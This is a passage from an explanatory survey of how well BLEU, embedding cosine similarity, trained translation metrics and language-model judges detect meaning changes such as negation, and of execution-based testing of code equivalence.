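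Embeddings are therefore far better than BLEU at finding texts about the same thing in different words. But texts about the same thing aren't always equivalent, and the same table shows that embeddings can score texts with different meanings as high as equivalent ones. With all-mpnet-base-v2, negated descriptions score higher (0.88) than those with synonyms (0.83) or French translations (0.65). With text-embedding-3-large, the averages for negation, synonyms, shuffling and translation all lie between 0.78 and 0.80, so no threshold could separate the equivalent texts from the others.

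The synonym and reordering rows need some caution. A program substituted the synonyms, and when Nikiema and colleagues also used GPT-4o to rate similarity, these pairs averaged only 0.72, so some substitutions may have changed the meaning. They describe the reordered texts as equivalent in one place and count them as different in another. The comparison between negation and translation doesn't depend on either row.

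### Negation, antonyms and word order

Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, tested embedding models that do well on standard benchmarks. In one example, Cao used nine models to compare the sentence "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with a paraphrase, "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity", and with a negated version. People had rated the paraphrase as almost equivalent to the original, 0.96 on a scale from 0 to 1. The paraphrase scored between 0.82 and 0.95, and the negation between 0.93 and 0.97. Eight models gave the negation the higher score, and the ninth gave both 0.95.

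The pattern is less extreme over a whole dataset than in the polar bear example. Cao negated the first sentence of each pair in the training part of STS-B, then compared that sentence's similarity to its negation with its similarity to the second sentence. When people had rated the original pair as nearly equivalent, the paraphrase scored higher than the negation in 77% of cases. In the other 23%, the models scored the negation at least as high as the paraphrase. When people had rated the pair as very dissimilar, the negation scored higher than the second sentence in 99% of cases.

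The second result may not be a mistake, because the human raters' scale gives a pair some credit just for being on the same topic. On that scale, "the horse is white" is closer to "the horse is not white" than to a sentence about tax. This kind of similarity is reasonable to measure, but it is different from meaning preservation.

Mahajan, Freestone and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Word Embeddings in the LLM Era*, reported angles instead of cosines, for sentences that a language model had written around 1,200 chosen words. A smaller angle means a higher similarity. With Sentence-BERT, an early and widely used embedding model, the average angle between a sentence and its variant was:

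| Variant | Average angle | Cosine of that angle |
|---|---|---|
| One word replaced by a synonym | 18.1° | 0.95 |
| Words jumbled | 19.5° | 0.94 |
| One word replaced by an antonym | 27.2° | 0.89 |
| Negation added | 38.5° | 0.78 |
| Paraphrase | 42.6° | 0.74 |

Antonyms and negation move the model's vector further than a synonym does, but a paraphrase moves it further still because it changes more words. In six of the seven models tested, negations were closer to the original sentence than paraphrases were. In the seventh, SimCSE, the difference was less than one degree. The effect of jumbling the words varied more between models. It barely moved the Sentence-BERT vector, but it moved the average vector from the language model LLaMA 2 by 52°, about twice as far as a paraphrase did.

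Word order also matters in PAWS, a dataset of sentence pairs that share most of their words but don't always mean the same thing. Both PAWS and a set of ordinary question pairs from Quora have yes-or-no labels. Parupudi's ten well-spread models had an average rank correlation with the correct labels of only 0.24 on PAWS, compared with 0.59 on the Quora pairs.

The consequences can be serious when a program acts on the score. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) examined a check meant to catch rewrites that changed an instruction. One instruction said to withhold a study drug from participants with chest tightness, and the rewrite said to administer it. The two texts had a cosine similarity of 0.96, so the check approved the rewrite.

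Frias also found signs that the better models' embeddings contain information about reversal, although in ordinary use the effect of changed wording is large enough to hide it. In natural writing, a reversal usually keeps most of the words while a paraphrase replaces most of them, so comparing the two confuses meaning with wording. When Frias wrote reversals and paraphrases that had equal word overlap with the original, the two best models reached an AUC of 0.79 to 0.90, depending on the model and task. These figures are rough because they come from only ten pairs of each kind.

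### What the SAGE benchmark measured

SAGE found that Jaccard similarity, a simple comparison of word sets, scored higher than the best embedding model on its test of "information sensitivity", 0.905 to 0.794. Jaccard similarity is the number of different words that two texts share divided by the number of different words that appear in at least one of them.

This sounds as though counting words is better at detecting changed facts, but the test didn't change any facts. Goel and colleagues inserted meaningless filler text into long documents, or deleted part of them, and checked whether the similarity fell by the expected amount. For a change affecting a proportion *p* of the document, they expected a similarity of

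1 − *p*/(1 + *p*) = 1/(1 + *p*)

According to this curve, doubling a document's length with filler (*p* = 1) should reduce the similarity to 0.5. A metric's score was 1 minus its average distance from the curve.

For insertions, this is almost the formula for Jaccard similarity. If a document has 200 different words and the filler adds 100 new ones, Jaccard similarity is 200/300, or 0.67, which is also the expected value when *p* = 0.5. Jaccard's average score on the insertion tests is 0.96, compared with 0.77 for the best embedding model. It has no such advantage on the deletion tests, where it averages 0.85 and Cohere's embed-v4.0 averages 0.87.

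The result does show that embedding similarity changes less than this curve requires when someone pads a document with filler. That may matter for tracking versions of a document, but it may be desirable in a search engine, which should still find the padded document. The result is little evidence of whether a metric would detect a missing "not". Jaccard similarity would certainly do badly at that. It gives the sentence without "not" a score of 7/8, because only one of the reference's eight distinct words is missing.

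### Anisotropy and the meaning of 0.9

Whether a cosine of 0.9 is high depends on the model. Many models produce vectors that point in roughly the same direction for all texts, a property called anisotropy. For example, the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) are perpendicular, so their cosine is 0. Adding a third component of 3 to both, to represent a large component shared by all texts, gives (1, 0, 3) and (0, 1, 3). Multiplying their matching components and adding the products gives 9, and each vector has a length of √10, so the cosine is 9/10, or 0.90.

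More generally, if two vectors of length 1 have cosine *c*, the added component changes it to (*c* + 9)/10. Cosines that could range from −1 to 1 now range from 0.8 to 1. The order of the pairs doesn't change, so the metric ranks them as well as before. But a threshold of 0.8, which would have been strict for the original vectors, now accepts every pair.

Parupudi measured the average cosine between randomly paired texts, which should have little in common:

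| Model | Average cosine of random pairs |
|---|---|
| all-mpnet-base | 0.016 |
| BGE-large | 0.308 |
| E5-large | 0.696 |
| GPT-2 (averaged token vectors) | 0.996 |

An evaluator who chose a threshold of 0.7 for all-mpnet-base and then switched to E5-large would accept many unrelated pairs as equivalent. Cao also found that the E5 models gave scores between 0.6 and 1 to pairs that people had rated as very dissimilar. BERTScore values also fell in a narrow, high range in the study by Nikiema and colleagues, where unrelated descriptions averaged 0.82 and the highest average was 0.95.

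Parupudi uses "anisotropy" in a slightly different sense, for models in which a few directions account for most of the variation between texts. In E5-large, the scores are high but the variation is well spread, and cosine ranks pairs as well as any alternative. In GPT-2, a single coordinate accounts for 41% of the variation, so the score depends largely on whether two texts happen to agree in that coordinate. This makes both the ranking and the threshold less reliable.

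To test this explanation, Parupudi removed the ten strongest directions from the vectors of nine models with concentrated variation. Cosine's average rank correlation with the correct labels rose from 0.32 to 0.42. Removing ten random directions barely changed other measures' advantage over cosine, so the improvement came from removing those particular directions. Parupudi cautions that this isn't a clean causal proof, since the removed directions may contain other information too. Most of the nine were language models not trained to produce similarity scores. For models built for that purpose, the main practical problem is the threshold.

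### Whether the vector or the distance is at fault

If embeddings give negations high scores, the information may be missing from the vectors, or cosine may be a poor way to compare them. Nikiema and colleagues tried to separate these possibilities by keeping the vectors and changing the measure. For code, they reported that Euclidean distance, the straight-line distance between two vectors, improved results by 24% to 66% over cosine. Their similarity scores for CodeBERT, a model trained on code and comments, were:

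| Pair of programs | Cosine | Euclidean |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalent, with superficial changes | 0.998 | 0.688 |
| Equivalent, in different languages | 0.992 | 0.595 |
| Mutant of the original | 0.999 | 0.758 |
| Unrelated | 0.966 | 0.331 |

The reported improvement is that Euclidean distance lowers the scores of mutants from 0.999 to 0.758 and those of unrelated programs from 0.966 to 0.331. But it also lowers the scores of equivalent programs, by 31% for those with superficial changes, and mutants still score higher than equivalent programs on average. Euclidean distance therefore separates unrelated programs from the rest more clearly, but it doesn't help to tell a mutant from an equivalent program.

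For text the change made almost no difference, and there is a mathematical reason. Bouhsine (2026), in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, proves that for vectors of length 1,

|*u* − *v*|² = 2 × (1 − cos(*u*, *v*))

so Euclidean distance and cosine always rank pairs in the same order. Many embedding models return vectors of length 1. Nikiema and colleagues did find lower scores for negated, shuffled and antonym pairs with another measure, a version of Jaccard similarity for vectors, but they don't report what happened to the scores of equivalent texts, so it is hard to call this an improvement. Parupudi compared nineteen measures, and on the ten well-spread models the best alternative beat cosine by an average of only 0.001 in rank correlation.

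The vectors contained information about negation, but the comparison didn't use it properly. All nineteen measures are fixed formulas, so none can be trained to recognize a particular combination of numbers as a sign of negation. Cao gave more weight to the dimensions that best distinguished negations from paraphrases in training examples, without changing the model, and reported significantly better results on negation tasks. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) examined the text half of models that match images with captions, and found that adding "not" shifted a text's vector in a fairly consistent direction, by 31% of the vector's length.

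A learned comparison can help more with some embedding models than with others. *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (2026) tested whether embeddings place expressions of measurement at sensible distances from each other. Fitting a simple linear model to the differences between vectors raised the rank correlation from 0.36 to 0.48 for one E5 model, but only from 0.33 to 0.36 on average. Another option is to change the vectors themselves. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) did this by further training existing models on examples of negation and hedging generated by a language model. Cao warns that such training may make a model worse at search and other tasks that depend on topic.

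So the problem seems to come partly from the vectors and partly from any comparison that treats all their dimensions alike. Replacing cosine with another standard distance is the easiest fix, but also the least supported by evidence.

### When cosine is arbitrary

*Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) shows that for some models the cosine between two embeddings is arbitrary, because equally good solutions to the same training problem give different values.

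Their proof concerns regularised linear models of the kind used to recommend films or products. Such a model gives each user and each item a vector and predicts the user's interest from their dot product, the numerator of the cosine formula. Regularisation is a penalty on large values that keeps the model from fitting noise. In one common version, the penalty depends only on the product of the user and item parts of the model. Multiplying one coordinate of every item's vector by 3 and dividing the same coordinate of every user's vector by 3 then changes neither the predictions nor the penalty.

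The rescaling does change the cosines between items. Two items with the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) have a cosine of 0. After the rescaling, their vectors are (3, 1) and (3, −1), and their cosine is 0.8. Steck and colleagues found that one permitted rescaling makes the cosine between any two different items 0, so each item is similar only to itself.

The result is narrower than the paper's title suggests. When the penalty applies to the user and item parts separately, the solution is unique apart from rotations, which don't affect cosine similarity. Steck and colleagues expect similar or larger problems in deep networks but offer no proof. Nikiema and colleagues cite the result as a challenge to embedding similarity in general, without mentioning that it concerns linear models.

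Bouhsine replies that the problem disappears if the vectors have length 1 during training, as they do with most contrastive losses, because the rescaling would change their lengths. Setting the lengths to 1 after training doesn't help, because training has already produced one arbitrary version of the vectors. Steck and colleagues had also suggested training with cosine as one remedy, so the two papers disagree less than their titles suggest.

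This seems to answer the objection for most text embedding models. Bouhsine also says that the scores of such models reflect "genuine semantic relationships", but that doesn't follow, because a score can be uniquely determined and still measure mainly topic and wording. Most of the models in Cao's polar bear example were trained contrastively, and they still put the negation closer than the paraphrase.

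## Judging whether a translation keeps the meaning

Researchers have tested BLEU and embedding similarity more thoroughly on translation than on any other task, because the organisers of WMT collect new human ratings every year and compare metrics against those ratings. These tests also include metrics such as COMET and MetricX, which are trained on past human ratings. Plain cosine similarity is not trained on ratings, so a good result for COMET is not evidence that cosine similarity works.

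### How WMT tests a metric

Most of WMT's human ratings in 2025 were scores that annotators set on a slider from 0 to 100. For two of the sixteen language pairs, annotators instead used MQM, in which they gave each error a category and a formula calculated the score. A minor error generally subtracts 1 point and a major error 5, so a translation with one major and two minor errors scores −7.

Lavie and colleagues used soft pairwise accuracy to compare metrics with these ratings at the system level. For each pair of translation systems, it compares how clearly the human ratings and the metric's scores favour one system over the other. It measures clarity with a p-value, which is roughly the chance of seeing such a large advantage if the two systems were equally good. If the p-value is 0.02 for the human ratings and 0.30 for the metric, the difference is 0.28, so the metric scores 1 − 0.28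 = 0.72 for that pair.

The segment-level comparison used only translations of the same source text and measured the share of pairs on which the metric and the raters agreed. Suppose raters score three translations 90, 60 and 60, and a metric scores them 0.80, 0.55 and 0.50. The metric agrees with the raters on the two pairs that include the first translation. It agrees on the remaining pair only if a difference of 0.05 counts as a tie. The program chooses the tie margin that gives each metric its highest agreement with the raters.

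Human ratings are a noisy standard. In *Hy-MT3* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), ten professional annotators scored 651 translations between Chinese and English from 0 to 100. The standard deviation of the ten scores for each translation averaged 15.57 points. Translation experts then revised the scores and averaged them to decide which of two translations was better. On average, the annotators agreed with that decision for only 54.7% of pairs, even though the experts had started from the annotators' own scores. A metric's modest agreement with one rater may therefore be partly due to noise in that rater's scores.

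### What training adds to an embedding

COMET also starts from embeddings. It turns the source, the candidate translation and usually the reference into vectors, then passes them to a small network trained to predict human ratings, rather than taking their cosine. *Embedding Similarity Is Not Quality Estimation* (Zaikis, Biondo and colleagues, 2026) describes a version without a reference, in which the network receives the source vector, the translation vector, and their absolute difference and product in each dimension.

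A small example shows why the extra input could help. Suppose a source has the vector (2, 2, 1) and two candidate translations have the vectors (2, 1, 2) and (1, 2, 2). Both candidates have a cosine of 8/9, or 0.89, with the source. Their absolute differences from it are (0, 1, 1) and (1, 0, 1). If raters usually mark down translations that differ from the source in the first dimension, the network can learn to give the second candidate a lower score. Cosine gives both the same score whatever the raters think. (Real embeddings rarely keep one property in one dimension, but a trained network can also use combinations of dimensions.)

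COMET-22, which WMT uses as a baseline, was trained on ratings collected at WMT between 2017 and 2019 and on one other set of ratings. COMETKiwi is a related metric that needs no reference translation. MetricX-25 is adapted from Gemma 3, a language model with 12 billion parameters, and was trained on human scores from 2015 to 2023.

### The rankings from 2024 to 2026

Trained metrics did best in the 2024 evaluation. Averaged over six tasks, a version of MetricX scored highest, at about 0.72, compared with 0.617 for BERTScore, 0.608 for chrF and 0.589 for BLEU.

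In 2025 came the split described earlier, with language models best on whole systems and older reference-based metrics best on single segments. In 2026, language models led at both levels, according to the WMT26 results that Zheng and colleagues reprint. This table shows the metrics that appear in both years, with one strong language model from each:

| Metric | 2025 system | 2025 segment | 2026 system | 2026 segment |
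|---|---|---|---|---|
| chrF | 0.789 | 0.554 | 0.890 | 0.601 |
| spBLEU (BLEU on word pieces) | 0.784 | 0.551 | 0.885 | 0.566 |
| BERTScore | 0.770 | 0.553 | 0.858 | 0.496 |
| COMET-22 | 0.709 | 0.539 | 0.862 | 0.610 |
| COMETKiwi-22 | 0.526 | 0.484 | 0.724 | 0.426 |
| GPT-4.1 (2025), Gemini 3.6 Flash (2026) | 0.849 | 0.489 | 0.924 | 0.736 |

The 2025 figures are averages over fourteen language pairs, and the 2026 figures are averages over eight. The two segment columns also use different measures, so a metric's rise or fall between them means little. The 2026 measure is the correlation, across pairs of translations, between the difference in their human scores and the difference in their metric scores.

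The older metrics led the language models by a small margin in 2025. YiSi-1 had the best segment-level result, 0.558, and BLEU had 0.543. YiSi-1 matches contextual embeddings token by token, much as BERTScore does, but gives rare words more weight. One entry, TASER, used OpenAI's o3 model both with and without the reference, and the reference raised its segment-level result from 0.499 to 0.549. Access to a reference may therefore explain much of the older metrics' lead.

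The control metric sentinel-cand uses only the translation, without the source or the reference, so it cannot check whether the meaning is the same. It still reached 0.494 at the segment level, slightly above GPT-4.1. A metric can evidently get close to 0.5 on this test from fluency and other clues in the output alone, so chrF's 0.554 is weaker evidence about meaning than it first looks.

Lavie and colleagues suggest several reasons for the unusual result, including harder source texts, longer segments and a wider variety of languages. They also replaced soft pairwise accuracy with ordinary pairwise accuracy at the system level, but the ranking barely changed. It is also unclear why the language models' weakness on segments disappeared in 2026, because the models had improved but the annotation method and the measure of agreement had changed too.

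Not every language model did well in 2026. In Zheng and colleagues' table, an entry using Llama 3.3 70B scored below chrF at both the segment level (0.510) and the system level (0.884), although they write that all the evaluators based on language models clearly outperformed conventional metrics.

### When the reference is worse than the candidate

BLEU, chrF and BERTScore all measure closeness to a reference, so they depend on its quality. In the 2025 human evaluation, the professional translators' reference ranked first on its own for some language pairs. But it ranked between 11th and 13th of 19 for English to Chinese and between 9th and 11th for English to Russian, below many of the machine translations that were scored against it.

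Lavie and colleagues compared each metric's system-level results on language pairs with good references and on pairs with poor ones. For BLEU, spBLEU, chrF, BERTScore and YiSi-1, agreement with human ratings was 0.14 to 0.16 lower on the pairs with poor references. It fell by no more than 0.05 for any other metric. For several language models that use no reference, agreement was higher on the pairs with poor references, by up to 0.20. Those models never received the references, so other differences between the languages may explain part of that gain.

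WMT26 (2026) planned to produce references by correcting machine translations or by generating and selecting synthetic ones. A corrected machine translation keeps much of the original system's wording, so overlap scores such as BLEU would probably favour that system and others that phrase things similarly.

### How large a BLEU difference has to be

Researchers often treat an improvement of 0.5 BLEU points (on the scale from 0 to 100) as meaningful. Lavie and colleagues tested this on pairs of translation systems, partly by measuring how far apart two BLEU scores must be before the difference is likely to be statistically significant, meaning that it would probably also appear in a different sample of sentences. They found that 80% confidence of significance required a difference of 0.87 points. In the 2024 analysis, the figure had been 0.89 to 0.97.

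Two systems had to differ by 3.0 BLEU points for 80% confidence that human raters would also find a significant difference in the same direction. A gain of 1 point can thus be a real gain in BLEU that readers would not notice.

| Metric | Difference likely to be significant in the metric | Difference likely to be significant to raters |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.87 | 3.0 |
| chrF | 0.66 | 2.8 |
| BERTScore | 0.0029 | 0.014 |
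| COMET-22 | 0.0041 | 0.017 |

These figures pool fourteen language pairs, and Lavie and colleagues warn against using them in place of a significance test or a human evaluation. They also apply only when both systems are scored with the same program and settings. Post scored the same German–English output with two tokenisers and got BLEU scores 1.8 points apart, about twice the 0.87 in the table. The figures do not apply to comparisons between two individual sentences, where a single missing word can change BLEU by far more than 3 points.

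### Languages with little training data

Overlap scores remain common for languages with few speakers or little digital text because they need no rated examples. chrF works in Icelandic or Northern Sámi as long as someone supplies a reference. A trained metric has to generalise from the languages in its training data. Lavie and colleagues note that such metrics are likely to give lower and more variable scores to translations into low-resource languages. Part of the score then reflects the language rather than the quality of the translation.

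*Pterodactyl*, an entry to the 2026 evaluation, had a related problem with Northern Sámi. Its developers had no rated translations and none of them spoke the language, so they made a test set by treating 1,000 existing segments as correct and damaging another 1,000 with random punctuation errors, missing words, added words and bits of source text. They admit that this is nowhere near equivalent to real data. Detecting a random insertion is probably much easier than detecting a fluent mistranslation.

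But a reference can be as hard to find as rated examples. In 2025 the references for English to Maasai weren't ready when the evaluation began, so BLEU and chrF could not score those translations. For the two language pairs without references, GEMBA-v2, which prompts a language model, had the highest agreement with human judgments of whole systems, at 0.764.

Overlap scores also missed some outputs that people considered complete failures. Some systems translated English into Serbian in the Latin alphabet when the task required Cyrillic, or into standard Arabic when it required Egyptian Arabic. Lavie and colleagues tested how well each metric picked out translations that had received fewer than 10 points out of 100. They used the F1 score, which is high only when a metric flags most of the failures and few other translations. For Serbian, a second human annotator reached 86%, GPT-4.1 74%,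 COMET-22 42% and BLEU 18%.

Some of these failures don't change the meaning. Many Serbian readers can read both alphabets, so a Latin version could preserve all the content for them. An evaluator who only wants to know whether two texts mean the same thing would need different labels.

### Systems tuned towards a metric

A metric becomes less reliable when developers use it to build the systems it later scores. Some translation systems generate several candidates and choose the one that a metric scores highest. Others use a metric as a reward in training. Suppose people would rate each of a system's four translations 80, and a metric gives them 74, 78, 83 and 85. The metric's errors average to zero, but the system chooses the translation with 85, whose score is 5 points too high.

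Preliminary rankings based on metrics can mislead. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) warned that its ranking might favour systems that use metrics to choose among candidate translations, and that a human ranking would replace it.

Lavie and colleagues measured how tuning systems towards a metric affects the metric's agreement with human ratings. They recalculated agreement using only systems unlikely to have been tuned this way, mainly general language models and public translation services. Agreement rose from 0.709 to 0.770 for COMET-22 and from 0.711 to 0.756 for MetricX-25. It changed by only 0.001 for BLEU, presumably because BLEU has a poor reputation and few developers now tune translation systems towards it. BLEU would lose this protection if developers started using it as a reward again.

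Language models used as judges may have a similar bias. Zheng and colleagues created TransRubric, a scoring system in which a language model checks a translation against a list of criteria, and used it to measure progress and guide development of their translation models. On translation to and from Chinese in one standard test set, their latest large model beat its predecessor by 3.6 points on TransRubric but by only 0.3 with a different judge. The larger gain on TransRubric is consistent with the model having been tuned to that system, but it doesn't prove this, because the two scales may not be comparable.

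The two judges behind these TransRubric scores were DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and a Qwen model. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash also received the highest average as a translator among models that reason before answering, 94.09, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 at 91.84. The other judge, an OpenAI model, ranked Claude first and DeepSeek fourth. This could be because a judge favors its own wording, or because the two judges count different things as errors.

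### Cosine between a source and its translation

An evaluator without a reference translation can use a multilingual embedding model to compare the translation directly with its source. *Quality Estimation Using Round-trip Translation with Sentence Embeddings* (2021) instead used cosine similarity to compare a sentence with the result of translating it into another language and back. The paper called it "obvious" that a cosine closer to 1 meant that more of the meaning had survived.

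Some evidence supported using cosine this way. Sun and Wang (2024), in *Textual Similarity as a Key Metric in Machine Translation Quality Estimation*, found that cosine similarity correlated more strongly with human scores than several traditional measures did, including the probability that the translation model assigned to a sentence. This shows that cosine carries some information about quality, but not that it can be used to decide which translations to accept.

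Welocalize, a translation company, used cosine similarity between Gemini embeddings to decide which translations could skip human review. It had replaced a COMET model with this score, partly to simplify its systems. Zaikis and colleagues tested this use of the score on 10,000 segments from six customer accounts, translated into 38 languages. Human reviewers had judged 41.1% of them acceptable.

Acceptable translations had an average cosine similarity of 0.951 with their source, and those that needed review had 0.947. Most scores in both groups lay between 0.94 and 0.99. The AUC for separating the groups was 0.627, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. Zaikis and colleagues explain that even a poor translation usually covers the same topic, mentions the same people and things, and uses related vocabulary. A missing negation or a wrong number changes little of that.

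They tried several fixes. Five dimensions accounted for a quarter of the total cosine, an instance of the anisotropy described above, but removing them hardly changed the ranking. Stretching the scores over a wider range left the AUC at 0.627, because AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Adding other distances between the vectors lowered the AUC to 0.561. The vectors all had length 1, so these distances contained no information that cosine lacked.

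Rescaling can help in one situation that they did not test. *Same Answer, Different Reasons* (2026) notes that cosines between languages have a different floor and ceiling for each pair of languages. It estimates the floor from unrelated sentences and the ceiling from sentences and their translations, then calculates

rescaled score = (cosine − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

and limits the result to between 0 and 1. With a floor of 0.30 and a ceiling of 0.90, a cosine of 0.75 stays at 0.75. With a floor of 0.60 and a ceiling of 0.95, it falls to 0.43. This never changes the order within a language pair, but it can change the order in a mixed collection such as Welocalize's, and so could change the AUC there. It could not help to separate good from bad translations into French.

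The AUC rose to 0.751 only when Zaikis and colleagues trained a classifier that combined cosine similarity with features of the text itself. These features, which they describe as "surface-level text quality indicators", together mattered more than the embeddings. For the best account, the share of words that the company could accept without review rose from 14.4% to 34.8%.

The improvement might not all come from recognising bad translations. The share of acceptable segments ranged from 27.4% in one account to 78.2% in another, and the random split put segments from every account in both the training and the test data. A classifier could therefore gain accuracy by learning to recognise text from accounts with a higher share of acceptable segments. Testing it on an account left out of the training data would show how much this matters.

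The COMET model that cosine had replaced also did poorly, with an AUC of only 0.631 on the same data, so the result doesn't count against cosine alone. Compression of the cosines into a narrow range can't explain COMET's result, since COMET doesn't output a cosine. The reviewers' standard may have depended partly on terminology and style preferences that neither score could detect. The experiment is good evidence that cosine is too weak for this decision, but it doesn't support the idea that any trained metric would be strong enough.

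### Negation, numbers, names and omissions

A metric's average performance on ordinary translations can hide how it handles a particular kind of error. Researchers therefore build challenge sets, in which each example pairs a correct translation with one that contains a known error. The metric passes an example if it scores the correct translation higher.

BLEU's behaviour on such examples is easy to calculate. Take the reference "Dr Osei said the patient should take two tablets before breakfast" and make one change at a time:

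| Change to the reference | BLEU | Meaning kept? |
|---|---|---|
| "Osei" becomes "Okafor" | 0.81 | No |
| "before breakfast" omitted | 0.80 | No |
| "tablets" becomes "pills" | 0.74 | Yes |
| "not" inserted after "should" | 0.73 | No |
| "two" becomes "ten" | 0.70 | No |
| "two" becomes "2" | 0.70 | Yes |

The scores depend on where the change falls and how many n-grams it breaks. The translation with the wrong name scores highest because the name is near the start of the sentence, where fewer n-grams include it. Writing "two" as a numeral lowers the score exactly as much as multiplying the dose by five.

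Two large challenge sets from 2022 test this more broadly. Amrhein, Moghe and Guillou built ACES, which covers 68 kinds of translation problem, from changed characters to errors that take knowledge of the world to detect. They recommended that developers of metrics give more weight to the source text and less to overlap with the reference. Karpinska and colleagues built DEMETR from about 31,000 English examples with 35 kinds of change. Metrics based on neural networks did substantially better on DEMETR than metrics that compare strings, but each had weaknesses. BERTScore was highly sensitive to untranslated words but only weakly sensitive to changes of gender. COMET was far more sensitive to a repeated word than to a change of verb aspect, such as "was reading" for "read".

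Lavie and colleagues, summarising the 2025 challenge sets, report that newer metrics could still give good scores to fluent text with irrelevant content and showed systematic gender bias. Training on human ratings doesn't necessarily prevent these problems. If most bad translations in the training data are also clumsy, a metric can learn to penalise clumsiness and still predict the ratings fairly well.

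Omissions deserve particular attention because they are common in real output and the remaining text is still fluent. Zheng and colleagues analysed 5,000 translations by their previous large model and found omissions or additions in 21.2% of them. In one example from that generation of models, an English headline reports a men's hockey team's "Chippy Exhibition Victory" over the University of Waterloo. The Chinese translation reports a narrow victory but omits that it was an exhibition game. Someone reading only the translation would have no reason to suspect an omission.

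### Deciding that a translation is free of errors

The WMT task closest to an equivalence verdict is deciding whether a translation is free of errors. WMT26 describes the aim as finding segments that people can publish or use without further human intervention.

The standard requires more than preserving meaning. A translation also fails if it has errors of style or register, such as the wrong tone, or if it doesn't follow an instruction supplied with the text. Participants may not use references, which rules out BLEU, chrF and BERTScore, but they could compare the source with the translation, as Welocalize did.

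WMT ranks entries by the Matthews correlation coefficient, or MCC, because error-free and faulty translations are unlikely to be equally common. Count the error-free translations that a system accepts (TP) and rejects (FN), and the faulty ones that it accepts (FP) and rejects (TN). Then

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is 1 for perfect decisions and about 0 for guessing. Suppose 200 of 1,000 translations are error-free, and a system accepts 100 of these and 50 of the faulty ones. It is right 85% of the time, and its MCC is 0.49. Rejecting every translation would be right 80% of the time, but its MCC is 0 by convention. WMT includes this reject-everything strategy as a baseline.

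*FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) describes a system that checks each segment for accuracy and fluency errors and each document for consistency errors. The system merges the results and marks a segment as error-free if no errors remain. Unlike a similarity score, this method produces a list of errors that an evaluator can read to check the verdict.

The system in *Pterodactyl* asks a language model, GPT-5.4, only for a quality score, then uses a cut-off to turn the score into a yes or no. Its developers had to choose the cut-off using older ratings, although the 2026 annotators would use a new method and compare several translations at once. So they preferred a prompt whose results changed little when the cut-off moved, even if another prompt had a slightly higher best result on the old data.

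The human labels also use a cut-off, a score of 85. In Zheng and colleagues' test, ten annotators' scores for the same translation had a standard deviation of almost 16 points. If WMT's annotators differ as much, a single annotator would often score a translation below 85 even if its average score was 90. Some disagreements between a metric and the labels would then involve translations that two people would also label differently.

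## Testing equivalence by running the code

People who rate translations disagree with one another, which limits how well anyone can check a translation metric. With code, researchers can run both programs on the same inputs and compare what they do, instead of relying on raters. This takes more work than computing BLEU or cosine similarity, but it measures behaviour directly, so researchers often use the results to judge metrics that are easier to compute.

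### The steps of a test

An execution-based test has five steps:

1. Fix the domain, meaning the inputs on which the programs have to agree.
2. Choose or generate inputs from that domain.
3. Run each program on each input, starting from the same state every time.
4. Record the return value, any exception, changes to objects, and outside effects such as printed text and written files.
5. Compare the records, using a rule chosen beforehand.

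Skipping part of step 3 or 4 can give the wrong verdict. Suppose two identical functions add an item to a list and return the list's length. If a tester passes the same empty list object to both, the first call returns 1 and the second returns 2. Or suppose one function sorts a list in place and another does nothing. Neither returns a value, so a tester who compares only return values would accept them as equivalent.

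Here are the results for the reference line `return a if a > b else b` and the two candidates from the earlier sections:

| a, b | Reference | Reversed comparison | `max(a, b)` |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 5 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| 5, 3 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| 4, 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| NaN, 1 | 1 | 1 | NaN |
| 1, NaN | NaN | NaN | 1 |

On integers, `max` always agrees with the reference, while the mutant, which reverses the comparison, agrees only when a equals b. With NaN, the mutant agrees and `max` does not. Both "greater than" and "less than" comparisons with NaN are false, so the reference and the mutant both return b. A tester who used only the last three rows would accept the mutant and reject `max`.

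A verdict of "equivalent" therefore means little without a stated input domain. NaN also complicates step 5, because Python doesn't treat NaN as equal to itself. A simple equality check would report that a program returning NaN differs from an identical copy.

### Functions that need an environment

Functions from real projects depend on more than their arguments. Meeus and colleagues use the term "input state" for everything that one run requires, including global settings, file contents and responses from outside services. Their AI agent replaces these services with mocks that return plausible responses and record each call. The responses must be plausible because if a mock web service always returned nothing, both functions might go straight to their error handling and produce matching results without running their main logic.

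The agent, Claude Code with Opus 4.7, reads the original function and designs ten input states to cover its branches. It is instructed not to look at the candidate at this stage. It then runs the original and the candidate in separate fresh copies of the environment, with the same random seed. The recorded results must match exactly, apart from tiny differences between decimal numbers. An input is valid only if the original runs on it without crashing. If only the candidate crashes, the result is a mismatch.

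The score is the fraction of valid inputs on which the two functions match. Meeus and colleagues treat a score as conclusive only if at least 8 inputs were valid, the original function produced at least two different results, and the inputs ran at least 80% of that function's lines.

A poor set of inputs can still meet these conditions. The reference function above has only one line, so any input covers all of it. Eight pairs of equal integers, from (1, 1) to (8, 8), would satisfy every condition and give the reversed comparison a perfect score. An agent that followed its instructions to test every branch would choose better pairs, so the result depends on the agent's choice of inputs as well as on the thresholds.

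The agents reached a conclusive score for about 90% of functions, but only about 80% in Rust. In the remaining cases, they couldn't compile or run the original function, or its results varied too little.

Most of the two to five minutes per function seems to go on building the environment. Meeus and colleagues also asked the same model for ten inputs in a single request, without letting it work as an agent, and tried to run 5,000 Python functions on them:

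| What surrounded the function | Share with a conclusive test |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.2% |
| Common imports | 3.1% |
| Imports and definitions written by the model | 8.6% |
| The same, with one attempt to fix errors | 12.8% |
| An environment built by the agent | 90.2% |

Scores from different agents had correlations between about 0.74 and 0.79, which Meeus and colleagues consider strong agreement given how much freedom each agent had. Two agents could still reach opposite verdicts on a pair, so labels from execution also contain some noise.

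### Unit tests, differential tests and fuzzing

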